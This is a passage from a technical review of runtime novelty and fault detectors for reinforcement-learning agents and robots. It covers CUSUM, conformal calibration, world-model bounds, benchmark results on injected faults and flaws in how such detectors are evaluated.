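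1 − (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005

This gives a p of about 1.7 in a million. At that rate, a robot would average 3.3 hours between false alarms, and designers would need many times that much ordinary data to measure the rate directly.

However, consecutive steps are rarely independent. A pothole might shake a vehicle for a second and keep the score high for 50 steps in a row. If all false alarms came in such bursts, the 99th-percentile threshold would still flag 1% of steps, but it would produce one burst every 100 seconds instead of one alarm every two seconds. Limiting false alarms to 0.5% of episodes would then allow about 84 false alarms per million steps. At the extreme, if the score were high throughout some episodes and never in others, the same limit would allow 5,000 per million.

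Designers can therefore infer little about the rate per episode from the rate per step unless they know how the steps depend on each other. Whatever the dependence, the chance of a false alarm in a 3,000-step episode is at most 3,000 times the rate per step. The figure of 1.7 in a million is thus close to the worst case, and a threshold based on it may be needlessly high. Calibrating on whole episodes is simpler. Designers record the highest score in each ordinary episode and set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of those maxima, which accounts for any dependence within an episode.

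### Accumulating small deviations with CUSUM

A threshold on single scores ignores a weak signal however long it lasts. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up deviations over time. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and its usual one-sided form is

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − v − k)

Here e_t is the score at step t, v is its ordinary average, and k is a small allowance called the slack. The sum g rises when the score exceeds v + k and falls otherwise, but never below zero. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h.

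Suppose the vehicle's prediction error averages v = 0.2, and the designers choose k = 0.1 and h = 0.6. After step 4, the road becomes slightly slippery.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| e − v − k | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum g | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

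The alarm comes at step 8, four steps after the change, although no single error reaches the 99th percentile of 0.6. On ice, an error of 3 would raise g to 2.7 and trigger an alarm at the first braking step.

Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. On the slippery road, g grows by about 0.175 per step, so it exceeds an h of 0.6 after about four steps and an h of 1.2 after about seven. If the scores are independent, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with h, so a slightly longer delay can make false alarms much rarer. But if a change raises the average error by less than the slack, the sum drifts back towards zero, and CUSUM may never detect the change.

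Nasvytis and colleagues used CUSUM to turn their time-series score, DEXTER, into an alarm, arguing that a rule based on single steps discards the history of the scores. Their version, DEXTER+C, sets the threshold so that the highest sum exceeds it in 1% of held-out ordinary episodes. On a signal whose noise became correlated partway through, DEXTER+C raised an alarm after an average of 19.8 steps for one-step correlation and 28 for two-step correlation. PEDM with the same kind of alarm rule never detected the change within an episode, which corresponds to a delay of 200 steps.

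However, a good score did not always lead to a fast alarm. When Nasvytis and colleagues severely rescaled the actions of a simulated robot arm, PEDM separated altered from ordinary steps with an AUROC of 0.95, but its CUSUM alarm took 196.6 steps to trigger, almost the whole episode. On Cartpole, a similar change triggered the alarm after 1.7 steps.

The published procedure also has a flaw that could raise the false alarm rate above 1%. The sum can fall below zero during calibration, but in operation it is reset to zero whenever it would turn negative. If four scores deviate from the average by −1, −1, +1 and +1, the calibration sum never rises above zero, but the operating sum reaches 2. If the software follows the published procedure, the threshold is therefore too low for the operating sum. DEXTER+C also has no slack, so chance deviations can build up over a long episode, and a threshold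 calibrated on short episodes would cause more false alarms in longer ones.

### The recurrent quantile detector

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, applied CUSUM to a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which predicts a range of possible next observations. Given a random number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9, the network outputs the value it estimates 90% of outcomes will fall below. Repeating this with different random numbers produces samples from the predicted distribution. The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory of earlier observations. A separate network predicts each quantity in the observation, without using the agent's action as an input.

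The detector draws 8 samples from each of 5 separately trained models. Its score is the average absolute difference between these 40 samples and the actual observation:

A_t = (1/40) Σ |o_t − ô_t⁽ⁱ⁾|

It then feeds A_t into CUSUM with a threshold of 0.01 and a slack of 0.0018.

Danesh and Fern tested it with trained policies in seven simulated environments, to which they added four kinds of sensor fault and four kinds of change in the dynamics. Memory helped. On the Acrobot task, a simulated two-link pendulum, the AUROC was 0.89 with memory and 0.78 without. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped with a slowly drifting sensor, but a detector that must wait 10 steps to check a prediction cannot respond sooner.

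RIQN raised an alarm on average 2.6 to 7.3 steps after a change, depending on the environment and the type of change, but it also raised false alarms on 7% to 17% of ordinary steps. Danesh and Fern consider such rates too high for practical use and call for improvement by orders of magnitude. The false alarms also make the short delays less impressive, because a detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random on 10% of steps would take only about 10 steps on average to raise one after any change.

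### A threshold computed by a world model

Zollicoffer and colleagues tried to remove the tuned threshold. Their detector uses DreamerV2, a world model that works from images. At each step, the model uses a summary of the history, h_t, and the newest image, x_t, to compute probabilities for a compressed description of the present situation, z_t. The detector compares this full prediction with three others, made from the history alone, the image alone, and neither. In the last two, a blank history, h₀, replaces the real one.

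To measure how far a prediction Q is from the full prediction P, the detector uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(z) ln(P(z)/Q(z))

This is zero when the two are identical, and large when Q gives a low probability to something that P rates as likely. Conditions count as ordinary as long as

KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t)] ≤ KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h₀)] − KL[p(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h₀, x_t)]

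The left side measures surprise, which is how much the newest image changes the prediction made from history. The right side measures how much closer the prediction from the image alone is to the full prediction than a prediction made with no information. In a familiar world, the left side is small because the history already predicts most of what the image shows, and the right side is large because the image alone is informative.

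For example, suppose an agent turns a key in a door, and z can only be "open" or "shut". Without the history or the image, the model gives each a probability of 50%.

| Situation | Full prediction: open | From history: open | From image: open | Left side | Right side | Novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key works | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.04 | 0.36 | No |
| The key no longer works | 10% | 95% | 15% | 2.38 | 0.36 | Yes |
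| The image alone is misleading | 10% | 20% | 95% | 0.04 | −2.01 | Yes |

The last two rows show the two ways the detector can flag novelty. When the key no longer works, the right side stays positive but the surprise exceeds it. When the image alone is misleading, it gives a worse prediction than no information would, so the right side becomes negative. The surprise is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the inequality must fail however small the surprise is. The real model works the same way, but with 32 variables that can each take 32 values.

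Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in MiniGrid (simple grid worlds), Atari games and the DeepMind Control suite (simulated bodies such as a walker or a humanoid). They then froze the policies and altered the environments, for instance by disabling a door, hiding the cars in a game or increasing friction. They compared the bound with RIQN and with PP-MARE, a simpler detector of their own. PP-MARE measures the average pixel difference between the images the world model generates before and after it receives the newest frame. Both RIQN and PP-MARE needed thresholds, which Zollicoffer and colleagues tuned for each environment or group of environments.

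In ordinary conditions, the bound had a false positive rate of at most 1% in every environment. RIQN averaged 31% in Atari and 28% in the Control suite, and reached 52% in MiniGrid. The bound also had the highest or joint-highest AUROC in all 12 Atari changes, in four of the five MiniGrid changes with reported scores, and in 16 of the 24 Control suite changes.

It performed worst when the dynamics changed. Its AUROC was 0.51, almost chance, when extra damping stiffened a four-legged robot's joints, and its timing was off by about 90 to 113 steps on average. In the boxing game, it took 52.6 steps to detect that one of the agent's arms had stopped working, compared with 22.5 for PP-MARE. RIQN was often faster in the Control suite, though this was partly because it raised so many false alarms, up to 68% on the Cartpole task.

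Zollicoffer and colleagues computed the AUROCs from the left side of the inequality alone, so the AUROCs show that surprise is a useful score but do not test the bound. The evidence that the right side is a good threshold comes from the false positive rates and the delays.

### Does the bound really need no threshold?

The bound doesn't require a hand-picked threshold, because the model computes the right side for each image. This is an advantage over RIQN, for which Zollicoffer and colleagues used CUSUM thresholds ranging from 0.1 down to 10⁻⁷. They also didn't need examples of novelty to set the bound.

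However, the bound is still a threshold, and its position depends on design and training choices such as the size of the compressed representation, the weight of the KL term and the form of the blank history. The bound also has no setting that makes the detector stricter or more lenient, so designers cannot use one to reduce false alarms. A false positive rate of 1%, if it applies per step, means a false alarm every two seconds on average at 50 decisions a second.

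The method also assumes that training has covered the normal environment. Early in training, the detector flags everything as novel. Even a well-trained agent may have seen only part of its environment, because it learns to take the routes that bring the most reward. In one MiniGrid test, the detector was supposed to flag contact with a goal that had stopped working. Instead, the first alarm usually came when the agent passed back through a door that it had only approached from the other side. Accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.91 after Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent from both sides of the door. A designer who has to choose suitable training routes is still tuning the detector indirectly.

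The theoretical support is limited too. Zollicoffer and colleagues show that the inequality should hold in ordinary conditions if training has reduced surprise to zero, the model matches the true environment, and the image alone brings the prediction closer to the full one on average. They do not prove that a novelty must violate the inequality. They also acknowledge that the bound is a useful approximation, not a strict guarantee, because the properties of KL divergence could cause a violation even when nothing has changed.

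### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that can guarantee a limit on the probability of a false alarm. Suppose designers have 99 ordinary scores and then observe one more from the same conditions. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new score has a 1 in 100 chance of being the highest. A threshold at the maximum of the first 99 therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 1%. This holds for any distribution of scores, even if the score is poor at detecting novelty.

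More generally, with n ordinary scores and a permitted false alarm probability of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 99 and α = 5%, k is 95. If k comes out larger than n, there is too little data for any finite threshold to give the guarantee. A limit of 0.5% needs at least 199 scores.

The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. With 20 scores and an α of 5%, the ordinary 95th percentile is the 19th smallest score, and a new score has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of exceeding it. The conformal rule uses the 20th smallest instead, which lowers the chance to 1/21 (4.8%). *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected percentile and so describes its error level as approximate.

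The counting argument fails for consecutive steps of one episode. Suppose half of all trips are on smooth roads and half on rough roads, and designers calibrate the detector on 3,000 steps from one smooth trip. The sample is large but includes no rough roads, so the detector may raise alarms at nearly every step of the next rough trip, even though rough roads are ordinary.

Designers of robot monitors avoid this by treating a whole run as one example. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) reduces each run to its highest score and calibrates on those maxima, so only the runs need to be exchangeable, not the steps within them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses whole-run calibration to bound the probability of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. Whole-run calibration requires more data. For a limit of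 0.5%, designers need at least 199 ordinary runs instead of 199 steps.

A single threshold for the whole run can also be needlessly high. If scores always peak at the start, when the robot begins to move, the threshold has to allow for that peak even at the end. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the constant threshold simple but conservative and describes a tighter one that varies over time. *Foresight* (2026) sets out such a threshold step by step:

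1. It computes the average score μ_t and a typical deviation σ_t at each time step of the ordinary runs.
2. For each run i, it finds the largest deviation, R_i = max over t of (s_t⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ_t)/σ_t.
3. It takes the (1 − α) quantile of these values, q̂.
4. It raises an alarm when the score reaches μ_t + q̂σ_t.

Even with whole runs, the guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour can undermine the guarantee. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) likewise assumes exchangeable runs for its bound on false alarms.

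### A claimed guarantee of detection

These guarantees all concern false alarms. Prashant and colleagues make the stronger claim that their detector guarantees a rate of detecting novelty. It combines five of the conditional autoencoders described earlier. For calibration, the trained policy runs for M steps in its training environment, and the detector sorts all 5M reconstruction errors from smallest to largest. The threshold is the error at position δ × 5M, where the user chooses δ between 0 and 1. In operation, a transition counts as novel if all five errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ.

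However, the calibration data contain only ordinary transitions, so the conformal argument applies only to them. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of ordinary errors, and about 95% of new ordinary errors will exceed it. For a single autoencoder, 1 − δ is therefore the false positive rate. Treating it as a true positive rate requires assuming that novel transitions produce errors at least as large as ordinary ones. This is plausible for many changes, but the previous section gave examples of autoencoders that reconstruct unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

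Even with this assumption, the guarantee is weak, because a detector that raised an alarm at random on 95% of all steps would also catch 95% of novelties. If the user instead sets δ to 0.99, about 1% of ordinary errors exceed the threshold, but the guaranteed detection rate is also only 1%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high true positive rate also raises the false positive rate, and they use five autoencoders to reduce it. But requiring all five errors to reach the threshold also makes novelty harder to detect. If the errors were independent and each reached the threshold 95% of the time, all five would do so only 77% of the time, which is below the guaranteed 95%.

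Exchangeability is also a problem because the calibration steps come one after another from the same running policy and so depend on each other. The five errors for each transition are related as well. Even the guarantee for ordinary transitions may therefore fail, as it did for the smooth and rough roads. Calibrating on whole episodes would restore that guarantee but would not extend it to novel transitions.

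Prashant and colleagues tested the detector in four simulated environments with 2,000 episodes each, half of them unaltered. Its overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, the highest of the five detectors in every environment. But the AUROC does not show whether the detector reached the promised rate at any particular δ.

### Guarantees for dependent steps

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) argues that exchangeability is generally the wrong assumption for observations that depend on earlier ones. It instead tests whether each transition fits a probabilistic model of the environment, using a method that resembles a series of bets. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the model at odds that are fair if the model is correct. If the model is correct, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the run lasts.

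For instance, suppose a model predicts that braking errors above 0.5 m/s² occur on 10% of steps, whatever happened before. A bet that triples the capital after such an error and multiplies it by 7/9 otherwise is fair, since 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. On ice, every braking step produces a large error, and the capital exceeds 100 after five steps. Like CUSUM, this method accumulates evidence, but its limit on false alarms applies to the entire run. However, a learned model is never exactly correct, so the monitor may eventually detect the model's mistakes instead of a change in the world.

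*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) combines conformal calibration with similar bets to bound detection delay as well as false alarms. It controls either the probability of a false alarm or the average time between false alarms. Because it relies on conformal methods, it suits exchangeable data, such as one summary score per run, better than consecutive steps.

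### Why few false alarms do not mean few misses

A limit on false alarms restricts how often ordinary scores exceed the threshold, but not where novel scores fall. In the braking example, the disagreement among three dynamics models was the same on ice as on dry road. A conformal threshold on that score would keep false alarms at 1%, but it would also detect the ice on only 1% of steps. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) calibrates on successful robot runs, so it guarantees only a limit on how many successes the monitor marks as failures.

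Mittag and colleagues note that a missed novelty may let a dangerous operation continue, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or lead operators to ignore the warnings.

Limiting misses requires information about the cases that the detector must catch. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) limits the probability of approving an unsafe policy for use in an industrial process, but it needs calibration policies that are already labelled safe or unsafe and drawn from the same distribution as the policy under test. The equivalent for novelty detection would be a labelled collection of changes representative of those the agent will meet later. A limit on misses calculated from such a collection would not cover a kind of change that nobody had thought to include.

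## How reliably do detectors find different kinds of change?

A varied collection of tests can show which kinds of change a detector tends to find or miss, though it can't contain every change an agent might meet. Mittag and colleagues released OOD-RL-Bench in July 2026 for this purpose. Its first experiment tests eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land upright. Eight quantities describe the spacecraft's state, covering position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. At each step, the policy fires one of three engines or none.

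A single frozen policy controlled the lander in every test. The detectors learned from 30 ordinary flights and scored 20 disturbed flights for each fault. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and each fault began at step 166 and continued to the end. For five faults, Mittag and colleagues recorded an ordinary flight and altered the readings afterwards. They applied the other four during the flight, because a stuck engine or different physics affects everything the lander does next.

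| Fault | What happens | Best detector | AUROC | False positive rate when 95% of disturbed steps are caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Every reading gains a random error | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensor dropout | Readings fall to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
| Shuffled readings | Some readings appear in the wrong order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
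| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% |
| Amplified motion | Every change in the state is too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Stuck engine | The lander repeats an earlier action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| Gradual drift | Amplification builds up over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Delayed observations | Readings are up to 10 steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
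| Change tied to one action | Motion changes only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

The table makes the detectors look better than they would in practice, because it shows the best one for each fault, picked in hindsight. An operator has to choose a detector before knowing what will go wrong. The last column also shows differences that the AUROC does not. For example, amplified motion and a stuck engine have nearly the same AUROC, but catching 95% of the disturbed steps means accepting three times as many false alarms for the stuck engine.

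### Why some faults are easier to find

Noise, dropout and shuffling all disrupt the smooth changes in readings during a normal flight. Shuffling changes only the order of a reading's values, so each value looks ordinary on its own, but a height that used to fall steadily now jumps up and down. The time-series detector detects this because it measures how much readings vary within a short window. It raised an alarm within one step on average for all three faults.

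The regime switch moves the readings away from anything in the training flights, so a density score rises at once. A density score also came first for the stuck engine, but it responds to that fault indirectly. The detectors receive the action that the policy commanded, not the one that the lander carried out, and the density score ignores actions altogether. It rises when the wrong action pushes the lander into unfamiliar states. Mittag and colleagues therefore warn against treating the result as a diagnosis of an engine fault.

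PEDM is best at finding amplified motion because it predicts the next state from the present state and action. Its performance depends heavily on the size of the change. In the main test, where each change in the state was 2.2 times its normal size, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927. This fell to 0.714 at 1.3 times normal and 0.608 at 1.15 times. Gradual drift is harder to detect than a sudden change of the same final size because it starts out too small to notice, but the benchmark counts every step from the beginning as disturbed.

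Delayed observations are hard to detect because every reading is genuine. Once the delay has set in, successive readings still follow one another as they did in flight, but they are paired with an action from a later moment. If the lander was firing the same engine at both moments, there is no mismatch to detect. A later test by Mittag and colleagues on the same simulated task supports this explanation. A transition-based detector that ignored actions scored 0.52 on delayed observations, while PEDM, which uses actions, scored 0.73.

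The change tied to one action is hard to detect partly because the benchmark counts every step after the fault begins as disturbed, even when the main engine is off and the lander moves normally, much like the cruising steps on ice. If the main engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that recognised all of those and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.635, almost the same as PEDM's. But PEDM's alarm never went off in any of the 20 flights.

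An early alarm also did not necessarily mean that a detector had found this fault. CUSUM was the fastest of the eight, with an average delay of 146 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. For amplified motion, PEDM ranked steps slightly better than the time-series detector (AUROC 0.927 against 0.899) but raised its alarm after 297 steps instead of 27.

### Scores that rise without a fault

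In many experiments, researchers insert a fault partway through an episode and compare the detector's scores before and after. This can make a useless detector look good, because scores often drift during an ordinary episode. For example, a dynamics model may make larger errors when a lander touches the ground than during free flight. If the fault begins during the flight, the later scores will be higher even if the fault has no effect.

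Mittag and colleagues avoid this problem with matched-time evaluation:

1. They fly the policy without a fault and record the detector's score at each step.
2. They produce a disturbed version of the same flight. For sensor faults, this is an altered copy of the recording. For engine and physics faults, it is a second flight from the same random seed.
3. They discard all scores from before the fault.
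4. They compute the AUROC by comparing the disturbed scores with the ordinary scores from the same range of steps.

Suppose a detector is blind to a fault that begins at step 4, and its scores rise during every flight:

| | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Flight with a fault from step 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |

Comparing late steps with early steps in the disturbed flight gives an AUROC of 1, because the late values (4, 5 and 6) are all higher than the early values (1, 2 and 3). In the matched comparison, both groups have the values 4, 5 and 6, so the AUROC is 0.5.

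One of the eight detectors came close to this extreme. It measures Lyapunov divergence, which is how quickly a flight moves away from the most similar stretch of a training flight. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early ones, but only 0.539 under the matched comparison. When they labelled the late steps of fault-free flights as "disturbed", the detector still scored 0.812. PEDM's score fell less under the matched comparison, from 0.935 to 0.874. Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is under the usual comparison. The density score tended to fall during ordinary flights, and its AUROC in the fault-free test was only 0.376.

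A simpler correction would subtract the drift measured in fault-free flights from the raw AUROC. OOD-RL-Bench reports such a figure, but only as a diagnostic. This correction can be too harsh. A detector that separated the disturbed steps perfectly would have a raw AUROC of 1, but if it scored 0.675 on fault-free flights, 0.175 above chance, its corrected score would be only 0.825.

Matched-time evaluation also has limits, because two flights at the same step may be in different situations. If a stuck engine keeps the lander in the air at step 300 when the undisturbed flight has already landed, any score that distinguishes flying from standing will separate the two. Mittag and colleagues deliberately count such differences because they are effects of the fault. The method can only be used to test detectors, since an agent in operation has no undisturbed counterpart for comparison.

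### Other ways that timing can pass for detection

Researchers have found similar problems outside reinforcement learning. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that many recordings end when a machine fails, so the anomalies cluster near the end. A rule that just marks the last point as anomalous then has an excellent chance of being right.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a clock as a detector of robot failures. The clock uses no sensors and raises an alarm after a set number of steps. On a task in which a robot pushes a block, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971, against 0.712 for FIPER, a published failure detector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The clock did well because successful runs stopped as soon as the robot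 finished, while every failed run continued to the 38-step limit. In 816 new episodes with a different robot policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500 to 0.965. Like drifting scores, these differences in run length reward a detector for the passage of time. A measure that gives less credit for late alarms largely removed the clock's advantage.

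These findings matter for older comparisons of detectors. Nasvytis et al. and Aljaafari et al. both labelled the steps before a change as ordinary and the later steps in the same episode as novel. Nasvytis et al. started each change at a random moment, which weakens the effect of drift but does not remove it, because the novel steps still come later on average.

On the Cartpole and Reacher tasks, their time-series detector, DEXTER, scored between 0.71 and 0.76 on all ten minor disturbances, whatever had changed. In nine of the ten cases, it scored lower on the severe version of the same disturbance. This pattern is hard to explain by detection alone. The time DEXTER's window takes to fill may explain the weak results on severe disturbances, but not the similar scores on minor ones. Drift could produce such a pattern, but Mittag and colleagues later found no significant drift in DEXTER's scores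 in six other environments, so the cause remains uncertain.

Across these benchmarks, PEDM is generally better at detecting sudden changes in the dynamics and time-series methods at detecting corrupted readings, but there are exceptions. PEDM scored 0.90 for a severe change in body mass on Cartpole but only 0.56 for one on the Reacher arm. Nasvytis and colleagues also tested two general-purpose statistical methods for finding changes in data streams. For correlated noise, these scored 0.66 to 0.78 on Cartpole but only 0.51 to 0.53 on Reacher, which has more quantities to monitor.

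### Predicting forwards and backwards

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility (ACTI), a possible way to tell a changed world from a transition that is simply hard to predict. ACTI uses a forward model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action, and a backward model, which infers the present state from the next state and the same action. If a transition is merely hard to predict, both models should do badly, and the difference between them should stay normal.

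ACTI computes this difference from the probability densities that the forward model, q_f, and the backward model, q_r, assign to what happened:

i_t = log q_f(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − log q_r(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

It then compares i_t with its mean μ(t) and standard deviation σ(t) at the same time step of ordinary episodes:

z_t = |i_t − μ(t)| / σ(t)

The anomaly score is the average of the last 20 values of z. A deviation in either direction counts, because a fault can make the difference unusually large or small.

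Mittag and colleagues compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments: the lander, a two-link pendulum, three walking or running robots, and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and repeated the procedure with each one, which matters because a detector might happen to suit one policy's behaviour. They also chose the size of each fault before running any detector, by measuring how much it altered the data, so they could not pick sizes that favoured their own method.

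ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead was widest for the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 and PEDM scored 0.827. With thresholds set to catch 95% of disturbed steps, ACTI raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary steps and PEDM on 22%. ACTI scored each transition in 1.7 microseconds, about 130 times faster than PEDM.

However, these averages cover only four faults: sensor noise, dropout, the regime switch and the stuck engine. The other five failed the screening in at least one environment, for example because making the fault larger did not reliably increase its effect. Delayed observations and changes tied to one action, the two hardest faults in OOD-RL-Bench, each failed in four of the six environments. In the environments where Mittag and colleagues could test them, ACTI scored about 0.68 for delayed observations in both the lander and Breakout.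 For changes tied to one action, ACTI reached 0.89 in Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 on the pendulum.

ACTI raised its alarm after 11.1 steps on average and PEDM after 12.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. PEDM had needed at least 115 steps on average for every fault in OOD-RL-Bench. Most of the improvement probably comes from setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of ordinary scores instead of the maximum. But this threshold also allows a false alarm on 5% of ordinary steps, and random alarms at that rate would alone give an average delay of only about 20 steps.

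### Where ACTI's advantage came from

To test whether comparing forward and backward predictions explains ACTI's high ranking, Mittag and colleagues built ACTI-Forward, which drops the backward model and keeps everything else, including the size of the forward model. ACTI-Forward's AUROC was 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was also significantly faster, by 2.2 steps, and slightly but significantly better on the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are correct at each detection rate. They therefore recommend ACTI-Forward, the simpler version of their own method.

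| Design choice | Effect on AUROC | Effect on detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 20 steps instead of using one | +0.040 | 4.0 steps slower |
| Giving the models the action | +0.010 | 6.4 steps faster |
| Using a separate baseline for each time step | +0.009 | 16.4 steps faster |
| Adding the backward model | −0.002 (not significant) | 2.2 steps slower |

The backward model can even make detection worse, as the vehicle on ice shows. Suppose that both models learned on dry road that one second of full braking lowers the speed by 4 m/s. On ice, the speed falls from 20 to 19 m/s. The forward model predicts 16 m/s, so its error is 3 m/s. The backward model starts from 19 m/s and estimates that the earlier speed was 23 m/s, so it is also wrong by 3 m/s. If both models are equally confident, the errors cancel and ACTI's score stays normal. The errors evidently did not cancel this exactly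 in the experiments, since ACTI detected most faults. But Mittag and colleagues suggest that the two models' errors may overlap, in which case the backward model would add little. They also suggest that the separate baseline for each time step may already correct for transitions that are always hard to predict.

Averaging the scores, a step separate from the models, made the largest difference to the AUROC. It helps because a lasting fault raises many scores in a row, while chance errors partly cancel out. PEDM scored each transition separately, so it did not have this advantage. The gain from averaging, 0.040 for faults of medium size, is about as large as ACTI's overall lead over PEDM, 0.041. Adding the same averaging to PEDM might therefore close much of the gap.

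The baseline for each time step suits episodes that always start the same way and pass through similar stages. A delivery vehicle that runs all day has no equivalent of "step 300", so its designers would need another way to choose which ordinary moments to compare each new moment with.

The study also shows how much the test method can distort a conclusion. In a pilot that used one policy and the usual comparison of late steps with early ones, giving the models the action as an input appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies and steps matched by time, the gain was 0.01. When Mittag and colleagues labelled the later steps of undisturbed episodes as novel, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect novelty.

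### From injected faults to real ones

In all of these fault benchmarks, the researchers inserted the changes themselves, usually one at a time and at a known moment. Real equipment can develop several faults at once, and these may come and go. The sensor faults in OOD-RL-Bench are simpler still because they alter only the recording. A real lander with delayed readings would fire its engines too late and might begin to sway, which would be more dangerous than the recorded fault and perhaps easier to detect.

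Results on physical robots are less favourable. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* tested five common out-of-distribution detectors on a robot whose policy succeeded in about 40% of its attempts. Their balanced accuracy in predicting failures ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 on tasks seen in training and from 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones. These figures are not directly comparable with the AUROCs above, because a robot can fail in familiar conditions and succeed in unfamiliar ones. They do show that a detector with high scores on injected faults may not predict a real robot's failures well.

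The policies were also frozen, and a baseline recorded earlier could become misleading if an agent kept learning. Most of the agents observed between 6 and 45 numbers rather than camera images. Breakout was the exception in the ACTI study, but its images measure only ten by ten cells, and a fixed random formula condensed them into 128 numbers before any detector received them.

None of these scores depends on whether the change was dangerous. In the ACTI study, the size of a sensor fault could reflect how far the readings moved from normal, and the size of an engine fault could reflect how much the executed actions differed from the commanded ones. A lander that drifts far off course but touches down gently can therefore count as more disturbed than one that follows its normal path until it tips over. An alarm one step before a crash also counts as a correct detection, although it comes too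 late to help.

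## Does an alarm come early enough to prevent harm?

An alarm prevents harm only if enough time remains to act on it. The novelty that triggers the alarm can also increase the time an agent needs to respond.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s. On dry road, full braking at 4 m/s² stops it in 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m. On ice, at 1 m/s², it needs 10²/(2 × 1) = 50 m. If it first brakes 30 m before an obstacle, it stops with 17.5 m to spare on dry road. No detector based on the dynamics can find the ice before that first braking, so even if the alarm sounds as soon as braking begins, the vehicle on ice hits the obstacle 3.7 seconds later at 6.3 m/s.

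Those 3.7 seconds are the buffer time, the time between an alarm and the harmful event it should help prevent. The alarm is too late for braking, because the vehicle would have had to detect the ice at least 50 m before the obstacle to stop in time. It may still be early enough for steering if the next lane is empty. If the icy road allows an acceleration of 1 m/s² in any direction, moving 3 m sideways takes about 2.4 seconds, during which the vehicle covers less than 25 m.

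Working out what is wrong also uses up buffer time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robot policies that act on images and verbal instructions, warns that the time spent computing a diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. A robot moving at 10 m/s travels 20 m during a two-second diagnosis.

### A robot arm that drops its box

Haider and colleagues (2024) tested whether novelty alarms come early enough to prevent accidents. They used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box from a table and moves it to a target. Its policy receives 25 numbers describing the gripper, the box and the target. They trained the policy for three million steps and froze it. In 100 ordinary episodes, it succeeded 99 times and caused no harmful events. They defined a harmful event as the box falling to the floor, or falling more than 10 cm onto the table.

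They then ran 100 episodes with each of five changes: a box twice as large in every dimension, a box 20 times heavier, a sphere instead of a box, a box placed near the edge of the table, and a box moving at 0.25 m/s. Three detectors, each fitted to 100 ordinary episodes, monitored the arm: a nearest-neighbour detector that compared single states, a detector that used a recurrent network to predict several steps ahead, and PEDM.

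Haider and colleagues first scored the detectors in the usual way, counting every step of a changed episode as novel. All three looked good by this measure, with an average AUROC of 0.90 for both the nearest-neighbour detector and PEDM, and 0.89 for the recurrent network.

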